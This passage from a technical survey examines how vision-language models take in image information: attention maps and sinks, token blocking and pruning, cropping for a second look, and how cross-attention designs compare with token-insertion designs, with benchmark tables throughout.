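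Because the end-of-image token comes before the question, it has to contain any visual information that might be needed to answer it, and the text tokens can't recover what is missing by attending selectively to hundreds of image positions. This could make small details especially easy to lose, although recognizing animals and writing captions require little detail.

Janus and VILA-U can also generate images, and VILA-U converts pictures into discrete codes as Chameleon and Emu3 do, but neither relies on a single token. Chameleon and Emu3 differ from them in starting without a trained language model and without an image encoder already trained to match pictures with text, which may explain the reliance. With only two such models, the experiments cannot separate these factors. Serra and colleagues also describe a fine-tuning method that spreads the transfer over many image tokens, which suggests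 that the bottleneck comes from training and is not fixed by the architecture.

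## Attention maps, relevant regions and second looks

Studying what a model takes from an image requires less computation with attention maps than with knockout or patching, because an ordinary forward pass already computes the attention weights. An attention map is a heatmap over the image that shows how much attention a text position, usually the answer position, gives to each image token. When the question changes from one about panel A to one about panel B, the bright area often moves to match. Readout alone can produce this shift, so the shift doesn't show that the model encoded the image differently for each question.

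### How a map over fixed image tokens follows the question

Let $k_j$ be the key at image token $j$, $d$ the length of a key, and $u_A$ the query that the answer position forms after question A. In one attention head, the share of the image attention that goes to token $j$ is

$$m_j(A) = \frac{\exp(u_A \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n} \exp(u_A \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})},$$

where the sum runs over the image tokens. In image-first order, only the query changes with the question, so a map that follows the question is no evidence of question-conditioned encoding.

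Such maps tend to form partway through the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, turned passages of text into images and asked four open models questions about them. In the first half of the layers, attention from the answer position was no higher on the relevant sentences than on the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, it was much higher. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model needs several layers to build a suitable query from the question.

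Reducing many heads and layers to one map involves several choices. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) average the answer position's attention over all heads in a layer. Each image token in LLaVA 1.5 corresponds to one patch, so they can draw the result directly on the picture. For BLIP-2, whose connector condenses the patches into a small set of tokens, they multiply the language model's attention by the connector's attention to the patches.

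They then divide the map by the one the model produces for a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image." For a single head in image-first order, this gives

$$\frac{m_j(A)}{m_j(G)} = C\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(u_A-u_G)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the generic instruction and $C$ is the same for every image token. Attention that a token receives under both prompts cancels out. For example, a patch of sky might get 50% of the attention under both, while panel B gets 30% under the question and 10% under the generic instruction. The raw map is brightest at the sky, but the ratios are 1 for the sky and 3 for panel B. Because Zhang and colleagues average the heads before dividing, the formula describes their maps only approximately.

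### The right region and the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether four open models attend to the right place on 4,370 TextVQA questions, using boxes drawn around the text that contains the answer. They divided the relative attention inside each box by the average for boxes of the same size across the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. In one case BLIP-2 answered "ama" when the text was "moma", so it had found the word but misread it.

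To test whether size caused the errors, they cropped the image around the box, enlarged the crop and gave it to the model along with the original. The table shows accuracy in percent. Small text covers less than 0.5% of the image, and large text covers at least 5%.

| Model | Small text | Small text, with crop | Large text | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
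| LLaVA 1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

The crop enlarges the text, but it also reveals where the answer is. Large text needs little enlargement, so its gains of 2.5 to 8 points are a rough estimate of how much revealing the location helps. Small text gains much more, 10 to 48 points, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the extra detail.

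Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pages of text. The models attended to the relevant sentences nearly as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, although the gap was somewhat wider in two models. The researchers then enlarged the relevant sentences to 1.5 times the normal font size for 1,000 questions and retested Qwen3-VL-8B. This corrected 219 answers and made 55 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. But 466 answers were wrong both times, so small print explains only some of the errors.

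Irrelevant text on the page also causes much of the error. When the page contained only the two paragraphs needed for the answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. With eight more paragraphs on the page, it scored 39.4. The answer position can therefore attend most to the right sentences and still take in enough from the rest of the page to produce a wrong answer.

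### Blocking distracting image tokens

If distraction causes errors, preventing text from attending to irrelevant image tokens should correct some of them. Liu and colleagues built a method on this idea, called adaptive information flow. For each image token $i$ and layer $l$, the method records $a_i^l$, the token's strongest attention link with any text token. It then measures how evenly these links are spread over the layers:

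$$E_i = -\sum_l p_i^l \log p_i^l, \qquad p_i^l = \frac{a_i^l}{\sum_n a_i^n}.$$

In a model with 32 layers, a token's entropy ranges from 0, if it has a link in only one layer, to $\log 32 \approx 3.47$, if its links are equally strong in all of them. Liu and colleagues found that tokens on relevant objects tend to have strong links in particular layers, while links to distracting tokens are scattered across layers. The method therefore blocks text from attending to the tokens with the highest entropy. It chooses how many to block, between 10% and 90%, by comparing how each choice changes the overall spread of attention. The extra computation takes about as long as generating one token.

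On V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution images, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 42.4% to 50.3% for LLaVA 1.5. Blocking the same share of tokens at random lowered LLaVA 1.5's score to 40.3%, so the gain depends on which tokens are blocked.

The method does not change attention among the image tokens, so the states at the image positions are the same with and without the blocking. When the blocking corrects an answer, those states must already have contained enough information to answer correctly, unless the model guessed correctly by luck. This is good evidence that some perception errors come from readout.

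Liu and colleagues also tried a mask that lets LLaVA 1.5's image tokens attend to the text after them, without retraining the model. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 49.8% on RealWorldQA and from 47.0% to 33.5% on a counting test. Letting image tokens attend to the question can therefore lower accuracy when the model has not learned to use that information.

Their results also show that raw attention can be poor at picking out an object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the fifth of image tokens with the strongest average links to text contained 28.8% of the tokens on small objects named in the prompt, 25.1% for medium objects and 21.2% for large ones. A random fifth would contain 20%. The low-entropy fifth did better, with 49.7%, 41.4% and 31.0%. Liu and colleagues take the attention figures as a sign that the model can locate the objects, but the figure for large objects is barely above chance.

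### Attention sinks

Raw maps mislead partly because some image tokens attract attention whatever the text is about. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that these tokens, most of which lie in the background, stay in the same places for every word of the question and the answer. They named the tokens visual attention sinks after a similar effect in language models, where the first token of a sequence or a punctuation mark often receives most of the attention.

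Sinks are useful because the attention weights in a softmax must add up to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and it does no harm on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing. In LLaVA 1.5, 35 system-prompt tokens receive at least 80% of the output tokens' attention in the middle and late layers, while the 576 image tokens receive about 5% (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*).

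Visual sinks have extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions of their hidden states. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as for the start-of-sequence token. Kang and colleagues classed an image token as a sink if its value in one of these dimensions was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole state. A question that comes after the image cannot change these values, so the sinks stay in the same place when the question changes.

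A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. For example, a token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as much, although it looks six times fainter on the attention map. Kang and colleagues measured these contributions and found that sinks add much less than other image tokens. Blocking text from attending to the sinks barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably.

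They also moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, but only in heads that already focused on the image. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, and by about a point on POPE. When they did the same in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers. Many heads seem to require a token that absorbs unused attention, even though the content of that token may be dispensable.

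The clearest example of a misleading map is in *From Senses to Decisions*, a June 2026 study of models that process video with sound. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues tracked attention in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni as it answered multiple-choice questions. The answer position's attention to the video faded through most of the model, then jumped at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. Most of the attention went to a few sinks, generally the first token of a frame, so the jump is weak evidence of a final check of the video before answering.

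They then blocked attention from layer 31 onward and measured accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of questions about people speaking in videos.

| Blocked links in the last layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24 |
| Answer position to video | 42.24 |
| All text to video | 42.31 |
| All text to video and audio | 42.52 |

Knockouts can miss information that takes another route, but the last test leaves no route from the video or audio to the text in those layers. The model must already have taken in everything it needed to answer. The questions required only a single letter, so the model might still draw on the video in those layers when writing a long description.

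Lin and colleagues found much the same with still images. When they removed all image tokens from the last 16 of LLaVA 1.5's 32 layers, its score on MME, a broad benchmark of yes-or-no questions, went from 1,866 to 1,872. Without any image, the model scored 971.

Attention can still show what a model is using if researchers correct for its average level. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked models to name a fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem in the same reply. After they subtracted each input's average attention, attention to the image peaked as the model named the fruit, and attention to the written problem peaked as it produced the number. Blocking the image at the first peak severely damaged the output, which confirms that the model was using the image at that point.

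The sharpness of an attention map is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the attention was and how many separate bright areas it formed, using 3,090 questions across three models. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. The attended areas still mattered, since hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA 1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The two sharpness measures don't account for where the attention falls, so a map concentrated on a sink can score as high as one concentrated on the right object.

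### Does selecting image tokens require the question?

Deleting image tokens partway through a model saves computation and also tests how much the question matters for choosing which tokens to keep. If the useful tokens can't be identified without the question, a selector without access to the question should do much worse than one with it.

This comparison is possible because Dynamic Token Merging, which Gu and colleagues applied to Gemma 3, also works in T5Gemma 2. In both models, its gate computes one score for each image token from the token's hidden state after the fifth layer. During training, a low score reduces the attention that a token receives in later layers. At inference, the model deletes the lowest-scoring tokens, so deleting 80% leaves about 51 of the 256. In T5Gemma 2, the image tokens have already attended to the question when the gate scores them, whereas image tokens in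 Gemma 3 cannot attend to it.

Gu and colleagues compared the gate with random deletion and with two rules that rank image tokens by the attention they receive. When 80% of image tokens were deleted, the gate beat the strongest of these alternatives by an average of 3.76 points across ten benchmarks in T5Gemma 2 and 3.55 points in Gemma 3. The table shows scores for five of the benchmarks and the gate's lead over the strongest alternative.

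| Benchmark | T5Gemma 2, all tokens | T5Gemma 2, 20% of tokens | Lead | Gemma 3, all tokens | Gemma 3, 20% of tokens | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 77.5 | 75.6 | 3.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 2.6 |
| GQA (scenes) | 71.6 | 70.0 | 2.6 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 3.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 72.0 | 67.8 | 4.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 3.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 69.7 | 63.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 6.6 |
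| RefCOCO+ (finding a described object) | 79.9 | 75.3 | 2.0 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |

Access to the question should help most on RefCOCO+, where only the text identifies the object. Gemma 3 did lose slightly more there after deletion, 5.5 points compared with 4.6 for T5Gemma 2, but it lost slightly less on TextVQA and GQA. Access to the question also did not prevent large losses on scanned documents, where T5Gemma 2 fell from 82.0 to 57.5.

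The comparison has two limits. First, the models differ in design and size. T5Gemma 2 has an encoder and a decoder of about 1 billion parameters each, while Gemma 3 has 4 billion in a single stack. Second, Gu and colleagues trained a separate gate along with the model for nearly every benchmark, so the gate could learn what that benchmark's questions usually ask about. On ChartQA, the gates kept 57–67% of the patches containing text labels, compared with 20% by chance. A chart question usually depends on titles, labels and the ends of bars, whichever bar it asks about. The results therefore show that selection can work without the current question when the type of task is known, but not that one gate could serve arbitrary questions.

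Results from an earlier method, LLaVA-PruMerge, suggest that this could be much harder. The method keeps the same tokens for an image whatever the question. Lin and colleagues report that it lost 160 points on MME, which they attribute to questions about the same image concerning different areas. A fairer test would train one gate on a mixture of tasks and compare question-first with image-first prompts in the same model.

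The gate also does more than pick out relevant regions. By the time it acts, five layers of attention have spread information among the image tokens, so a surviving token may carry content from its deleted neighbors. In Gemma 3, one attention-based rule kept more of the patches showing the evidence for ChartQA answers than the gate did (27.0% versus 23.3%), but it scored 70.6 on those questions, while the gate scored 80.5.

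### Taking a second look

A second look gives the encoder new pixels, whereas blocking and deletion can only make better use of what the first encoding preserved. The model first processes the whole image with the question. The system then uses the model's attention map or a written request to select a region, crops it from the original image, enlarges it and runs the encoder on it. The model answers with the extra tokens available.

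Cropping helps because the cropped region covers more of the encoder's patches. LLaVA 1.5's encoder accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. When a photograph 1,344 pixels wide is shrunk to fit, a word that spans 84 pixels shrinks to 21, the width of one and a half patches. A crop 336 pixels wide needs no shrinking, so the same word spans six patches.

Zhang and colleagues automated this with ViCrop, which slides windows of several sizes over the relative attention map and picks one with a clear peak. They place the crop's tokens between the full image's tokens and the question, so in LLaVA 1.5 the question can improve the crop's representation only by determining which pixels are cropped.

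The next table compares cropping with Liu and colleagues' blocking method in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Blocking | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.8 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| V\* | 42.4 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 55.6 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| MMStar | 33.1 | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| POPE | 85.4 | 88.7 | 87.2 |

Cropping does better on the two benchmarks that depend most on fine detail, and blocking does better on the others. Liu and colleagues also tried up to nine masks for each TextVQA image and counted a success if any of them gave the correct answer, but the success rate was still only 49.9%. Much of the small text was probably illegible in the original image tokens, so no mask could recover it.

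A model can locate a detail that is too small for it to read, but the images in V\* are so large that shrinking them can erase the object in question. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computed an attention map for each block and joined the maps before choosing a crop. Without this step, cropping reached only 47.6% on V\*.

The choice of region matters more than the extra tokens. Crops chosen with separate vision models raised TextVQA accuracy to at most 49.4%, compared with 55.2% for crops chosen using the model's own attention. ViCrop helps little with counting or relations between objects, because it selects a single region. It also adds about a second per question on a GPU. *Catching the Details* (2026) proposes training a small component to predict the region instead, arguing that attention-based selection needs several passes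 and is less accurate.

When an image is a page of text that the system also has in digital form, the system can redraw the page instead of cropping it. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B process each page once, took the eight image tokens that received the most attention in the later layers, and enlarged the words at those positions for a second pass. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, F1 rose from 39.7 to 46.9, while the average number of image tokens across the four test sets rose only from 268 to 291. Enlarging random words gave an F1 of 41.8, and slightly enlarging the whole page gave 41.4. When they blurred the pages, the gain grew to 17.6 points, as one would expect if legibility were part of the problem.

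Commercial models now take second looks through tools. In January 2026 Google added Agentic Vision to Gemini 3 Flash. The model plans its steps, writes Python code to crop, enlarge or annotate the image, and receives the result as new input before it answers, as described in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Adds “Agentic Vision” to Gemini 3 Flash* (2026). At launch the model could zoom without instruction, but it often needed an explicit request to rotate images or do visual arithmetic, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*.

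Google reported a "consistent 5-10% quality boost across most vision benchmarks", in a statement quoted by 9to5Google. That figure covers everything the model does with code, including calculations, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of looking again. A crop requested this way comes after the question, so its tokens can attend to the question, unlike the tokens of ViCrop's crops in LLaVA 1.5.

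## Cross-attention, token insertion and interleaved input compared

The models discussed so far use token insertion. In the cross-attention design, image features stay outside the sequence and text positions attend to them. The question therefore determines which image information reaches the text positions, as in image-first token insertion. The question cannot change the image features themselves, even when it comes before the image.

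### How Flamingo reads an image

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), which describes a family of DeepMind models, made the cross-attention design widely known. The models add new cross-attention layers between the existing layers of a trained language model, whose weights stay frozen. A frozen vision encoder turns the image into features, and a connector called the Perceiver Resampler condenses them into 64 vectors. Neither the encoder nor the resampler receives any text.

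In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. For text position $i$, image vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a single attention head,

$$c_i^{l} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(q_i^{l}\cdot k_j^{l}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(q_i^{l}\cdot k_n^{l}/\sqrt{d})}\,v_j^{l},$$

$$q_i^{l} = W_Q^{l}h_i^{l}, \qquad k_j^{l} = W_K^{l}y_j, \qquad v_j^{l} = W_V^{l}y_j.$$

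Flamingo multiplies the layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$ before adding it to the text position's hidden state. The scalar $\alpha$ is learned and starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model. Without this gate, the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo's combined score on five benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became less stable.

### What the question can change

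Cross-attention does not make the image encoding depend on the question, even though the question's tokens supply the queries. The text state $h_i^l$ changes with the layer and the question, but the image vector $y_j$ is the same at every layer and does not depend on the text. Each layer computes its keys and values by applying its own fixed matrices to $y_j$, so they are also the same for every question. The earlier toy example, in which the question attended only to two image tokens, is in effect a cross-attention layer.

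Inserted image tokens can attend to any text that comes before them, such as a system prompt, an earlier turn or a question. With cross-attention, the image features cannot attend to any text, so a stored copy stays valid for any prompt and any question position.

Flamingo's largest model scored 56.3% on VQAv2 with two text-only examples in the prompt and 67.6% with 32 examples that included images. The examples could not change the features of the image being asked about, so the whole gain came from processing at the text positions.

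The order of text and images still matters. In Flamingo, a text token attends only to the last image before it, so the tokens of a question placed before the image normally cannot attend to it. This is a design choice, because the image features are outside the causal sequence and a mask can let earlier text attend to them. When training on webpages, Alayrac and colleagues randomly let the text attend to the next image instead of the previous one about half the time, which worked slightly better than always using one or the other. With token insertion and a causal mask, text cannot attend to an image that follows it.

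### The two designs trained alike

Cross-attention models usually score below insertion models on charts and documents, but they also tend to have older or smaller training sets. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, separated the design from the training. They gave the same text-only model, Helium1-2B, the same vision encoder and training data, and connected the two by token insertion or by cross-attention. They identify five differences between the designs:

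- Cross-attention adds new weights, whereas insertion uses the same attention weights for text and image.
- Insertion computes one softmax over text and image together and gives both kinds of token a position in time. Plain cross-attention computes a softmax over the image alone.
- Cross-attention adds extra attention layers next to the existing ones.
- Insertion updates the image tokens in every layer, through attention and the feed-forward network. Cross-attended features stay fixed.
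- Insertion lets text attend to all earlier images. In their cross-attention models, text attends only to the most recent one.

They also converted a finished insertion model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to cross-attention. The table gives benchmark scores for both experiments.

| Benchmark | Helium, insertion | Helium, cross-attention | Qwen, original | Qwen, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 80.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
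| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 87.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 745 | 722 | 796 | 783 |
| TextVQA | 74.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| AI2D | 64.6 | 66.2 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| GQA | 54.0 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| MME | 1,676 | 1,731 | 2,224 | 1,910 |

With identical training, cross-attention scored an average of 1.5% lower than token insertion, based on the relative difference on each benchmark. It did slightly better on AI2D, GQA and MME and fell furthest behind on InfographicVQA and ChartQA. The InfographicVQA gap stayed between 3.1 and 5.6 points when Böhle and colleagues varied the maximum image size, so low resolution alone does not explain it.

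The converted Qwen model scored 6.8% lower on average. Much of this comes from InfographicVQA, where it lost 17.7 points; the average loss on the other eight benchmarks was 4.7%. Part of the loss is probably due to the conversion itself, because Böhle and colleagues trained only the new layers and the last four blocks of the vision encoder, while the rest of the model kept weights that Alibaba had trained for inserted image tokens. The 1.5% figure is therefore a better estimate of how much the design lowers scores, although it comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model.

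Cross-attention uses much less memory than token insertion. Suppose a 30-layer model receives a prompt with 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens. Insertion stores a key-value pair for each of the 1,100 tokens in every layer, or 33,000 pairs in total. Cross-attention stores 3,000 pairs for the text, plus 1,000 image features from which each layer can compute its own keys and values. Böhle and colleagues measured resource use on one GPU, using a video stream in which the model writes five text tokens after each frame.

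| Design | Training speed (text tokens per second) | Training memory (GB) | Video frames per second | Memory in use (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 1,817 | 32.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Weights shared with self-attention | 1,845 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Softmax over image and recent text | 1,560 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Cross-attention replaces some self-attention | 1,995 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
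| Image features updated | 1,504 | 57.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Token insertion | 1,501 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 29.5 |

Including recent text in the softmax left average accuracy about the same as in plain cross-attention, and sharing weights lowered it slightly. These two differences therefore explain little of token insertion's advantage.

Compressing the image before inserting it also saves memory, but it lowers accuracy more than cross-attention does. Böhle and colleagues tested this with a Q-Former, a small network in which a fixed number of learned vectors collect information from the image features. Some Q-Formers also take the question as input, but this one received only the image. Reducing 1,156 image tokens to 128 lowered Helium's average score from 69.8 to 63.8, and reducing them to 32 lowered it to 59.9. A cross-attention model scored 68.1. The losses were largest on charts and documents, where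 the score fell from 74.2 to 62.7 with 128 tokens and 56.0 with 32, while scores on general questions fell by less than four points. Cross-attention keeps every image feature available when the question arrives, but the Q-Former has already discarded some of the information by then.

### Do the image features need updating?

In a smaller experiment, Böhle and colleagues tested the effect of updates by passing the cross-attended features through the language model's feed-forward networks. This raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.0. Scores rose by 2.4 points on charts and documents and 2.5 on tests of reading text, but fell by 0.9 on general questions.

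A feed-forward network works on one feature at a time, so these updates added no information from the question or from other parts of the image. Some of token insertion's advantage on dense documents may therefore come simply from further processing of the image in the language model. Updating the features improved results but raised training memory from 32.9 to 57.8 GB.

Models trained with token insertion do not seem to need to update image tokens at every layer. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports limited losses when image states stay fixed after layer 24 and text continues to attend to them. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), image tokens could skip the first six layers with general performance unchanged or slightly better. Together, these results suggest that useful updates most likely happen in the middle layers, although they come from different models and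 tests.

*From Inheritance to Saturation* (2026) writes such a freeze as

$$\Delta H_V^{a} = 0, \qquad \Delta H_V^{f} = 0,$$

where the terms are what attention and the feed-forward network would have added to the image states. A frozen layer of this kind works much like cross-attention with a shared softmax, because text reads image states that no longer change. The two designs are thus the ends of a range, and a single model can use insertion in some layers and something close to cross-attention in others.

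Fixed image states can still be necessary. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) finds that image states become largely interchangeable across layers, but removing them early still damages longer outputs. Early removal does less damage to single-token answers.

### MOSS-VL, a recent cross-attention model

The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (OpenMOSS Team, 2026) describes an open model, released in August 2026, whose text positions can reach the image only through cross-attention. Of its 48 layers, 36 come from the language model Qwen3-8B and 12 are new cross-attention layers with gates like Flamingo's. Text can attend to every earlier frame of a video instead of only the latest. The model encodes each frame as it arrives and appends the frame's keys and values to a separate cache, so it can take in new frames while still writing a reply.

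The next table compares it with Qwen3-VL-8B, an insertion model built on the same language model.

| Benchmark | MOSS-VL | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| V\* (small details) | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| MMStar | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| DocVQA | 89.6 | 96.1 |
| InfographicVQA | 68.9 | 83.4 |
| MuirBench (several images) | 39.9 | 64.4 |
| MMMU (expert-level questions) | 51.1 | 69.6 |

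The large loss on InfographicVQA matches the result from the converted Qwen model. But MOSS-VL does better on V\*, so fixed features can preserve small details that text positions can retrieve. Infographics may be hard for another reason, such as having to combine text and symbols from many parts of a page. The comparison also reflects differences in training. The OpenMOSS team attributes the weakness on MMMU and documents to training that favors real-time video and to the lack of an extended reasoning mode.

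The speed comparison better isolates the effect of the design. With the vision encoder's output matched, MOSS-VL began its reply 2.8 times as fast as Qwen3-VL-8B for the shortest visual input and 5.1 times as fast for the longest, even though it has more parameters.

A version with further training for live video had the best average among open streaming models on three of four benchmarks. It scored 66.0 on a test of alerting the user at the right moment, compared with 37.5 for the best competitor. It had learned from examples when to speak and when to stay silent, so the result does not show how much cross-attention contributed.

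### One sequence under both designs

Conversations and agent tasks often mix several images with text. The terms image-first and question-first don't describe these prompts as a whole, because each image has its own position relative to each piece of text. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the cheapest Friday flight. The agent receives a screenshot of the search results, clicks "Next page" and receives another. The user then asks which airline was cheapest on the first page. Both screenshots come after the user's first request and before the second.

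The table shows what each part of the sequence can attend to, leaving out earlier tokens in the same part. Many models put delimiter tokens before and after each image, but the table includes only the closing ones. The cross-attention column is for models like CASA, where the latest image is the only one text can attend to.

| Part of the sequence | Token insertion | Windowed cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
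| Task | Nothing earlier | Nothing earlier |
| Screenshot 1 | Task | No text or other image |
| Delimiter 1 | Task, screenshot 1 | Task, screenshot 1 |
| Click | Task, screenshot 1, delimiter 1 | Task, delimiter 1, screenshot 1 |
| Screenshot 2 | Task, screenshot 1, delimiter 1, click | No text or other image |
| Delimiter 2 | Everything above | Task, delimiter 1, click, screenshot 2 |
| Follow-up question | Everything above | Task, both delimiters, click, screenshot 2 |

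Under token insertion, the task can influence how the model represents both screenshots, and the click can also influence the second. The follow-up question cannot change either representation. Its tokens can still attend to all of screenshot 1's tokens, so the model can retrieve the airline if screenshot 1's tokens contain it.

Under windowed cross-attention, the task cannot influence either screenshot's features, and the follow-up question's tokens cannot attend to screenshot 1. The model can therefore get the airline's name only from delimiter 1 or the text of the click. Delimiter 1 can attend to both the task and the screenshot, so its state could include the prices and airlines relevant to the task. But that state is fixed before the follow-up arrives, so it may lack details that matter only to that question. MOSS-VL avoids this loss by keeping the earlier images available, but its cache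 grows as a result.

The same rules apply to ordinary chat, where only token insertion lets a newly uploaded photograph's representation depend on the conversation so far.

### When one image conditions another

Token insertion also lets an image influence how the language model processes the images after it. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested this with pairs of drawings. A label marked one irregular shape in the first drawing, and the model had to find the identical shape among four in the second. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the first drawing did not affect the vision encoder's output for the second, so the comparison had to take place in the language model.

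Zhang then blocked 32 attention heads in that model from carrying information from the first drawing to the tokens of the second. Accuracy fell by 15.2 points, from about 41% to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. In InternVL3.5-8B, blocking 16 heads lowered accuracy by 24.2 points. Both models therefore depend on image tokens that carry information from earlier in the input, though it is much less clear that placing the question earlier helps. If the question comes after both drawings, the model begins comparing their tokens before it has processed the question.

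Cross-attention removes this route because the features of one image never attend to those of another. Text positions have to make the comparison instead. MOSS-VL's low score on MuirBench fits this limitation, but its high score on BLINK does not, since BLINK includes questions about matching points across two images.

Attention between images can also cause errors. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied replies that mix up details from different images. They found that each image's tokens attend strongly to that image's own delimiter, which tags them by adding the same vector to each. Removing the delimiters or replacing them with other special tokens lowered performance by about 10 percentage points.

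Lee and colleagues then strengthened the tags by multiplying the delimiters' hidden states by a constant greater than one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this halved the attention from the third image to the first two and raised accuracy on MuirBench from 37.3% to 42.4%. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and hardly at all in InternVL3-8B.

### Delimiters as stores of visual information

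The causal mask limits what each delimiter can contain. An opening delimiter comes before its image, so it can tag the image but cannot hold information about it. A closing delimiter can attend to the whole image and carry a summary forward to later text, which can attend to the delimiter.

The effect of blocking attention to a single token depends on the other routes by which image information can reach the text. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon-7B's score on VQAv2 fell from 0.51 to 0.25 when text could not attend to the end-of-image token. LLaVA-OneVision's score stayed at 0.80; in that model, text attends directly to the image tokens.

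Windowed cross-attention removes that direct route for past images. Böhle and colleagues applied it to video, with each window holding one frame and the closing delimiters already present in Qwen's prompt format. Question tokens at the end of a clip could attend to the whole last frame, but could access earlier frames only through their delimiters. After training on video, the model scored 3.9% below the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B on average.

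They take this as a sign that the delimiters store useful visual information. The score alone is indirect evidence, because some video questions need only the last frame or general knowledge. A version that could attend to all frames scored 1.0 to 4.3 points higher across the six tests, so the delimiters did not fully replace access to the frames. Deleting the delimiters or swapping them between videos would measure how much they contribute.

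## Encoders and connectors that read the question

A designer can let the question change the image tokens without moving any text in the prompt. The question can enter in the vision encoder, which is the earliest point, in the connector, or later, inside the language model, where a different attention mask lets image tokens attend to text that follows them. Systems of all three kinds usually score higher than their baselines, but much of the improvement often remained when researchers withheld the question and kept the other changes.

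### Relaxing the causal mask

Pei and colleagues tested their three altered masks on LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, without retraining the models. They report that access to all later tokens helps with tasks that use sequences of images, such as navigation. Access to later image tokens alone helps with comparing pictures, and access to later text alone helps with questions about text in images. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of their 13 tests.

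| Test and model | Causal mask | Later text | Later image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions, 7B | 32.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Textbook questions, 13B | 49.5 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| OCR-VQA (text on book covers), 7B | 22.5 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| OCR-VQA, 13B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| DocVQA, 7B | 45.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| DocVQA, 13B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 46.0 |
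| State change (image sequences), 7B | 30.0 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| State change, 13B | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 37.0 |

Most of these differences are small. The scores move in steps of half a point, as they would on tests of 200 questions. On a test of that size, the 7B model's gain on OCR-VQA is one more correct answer.

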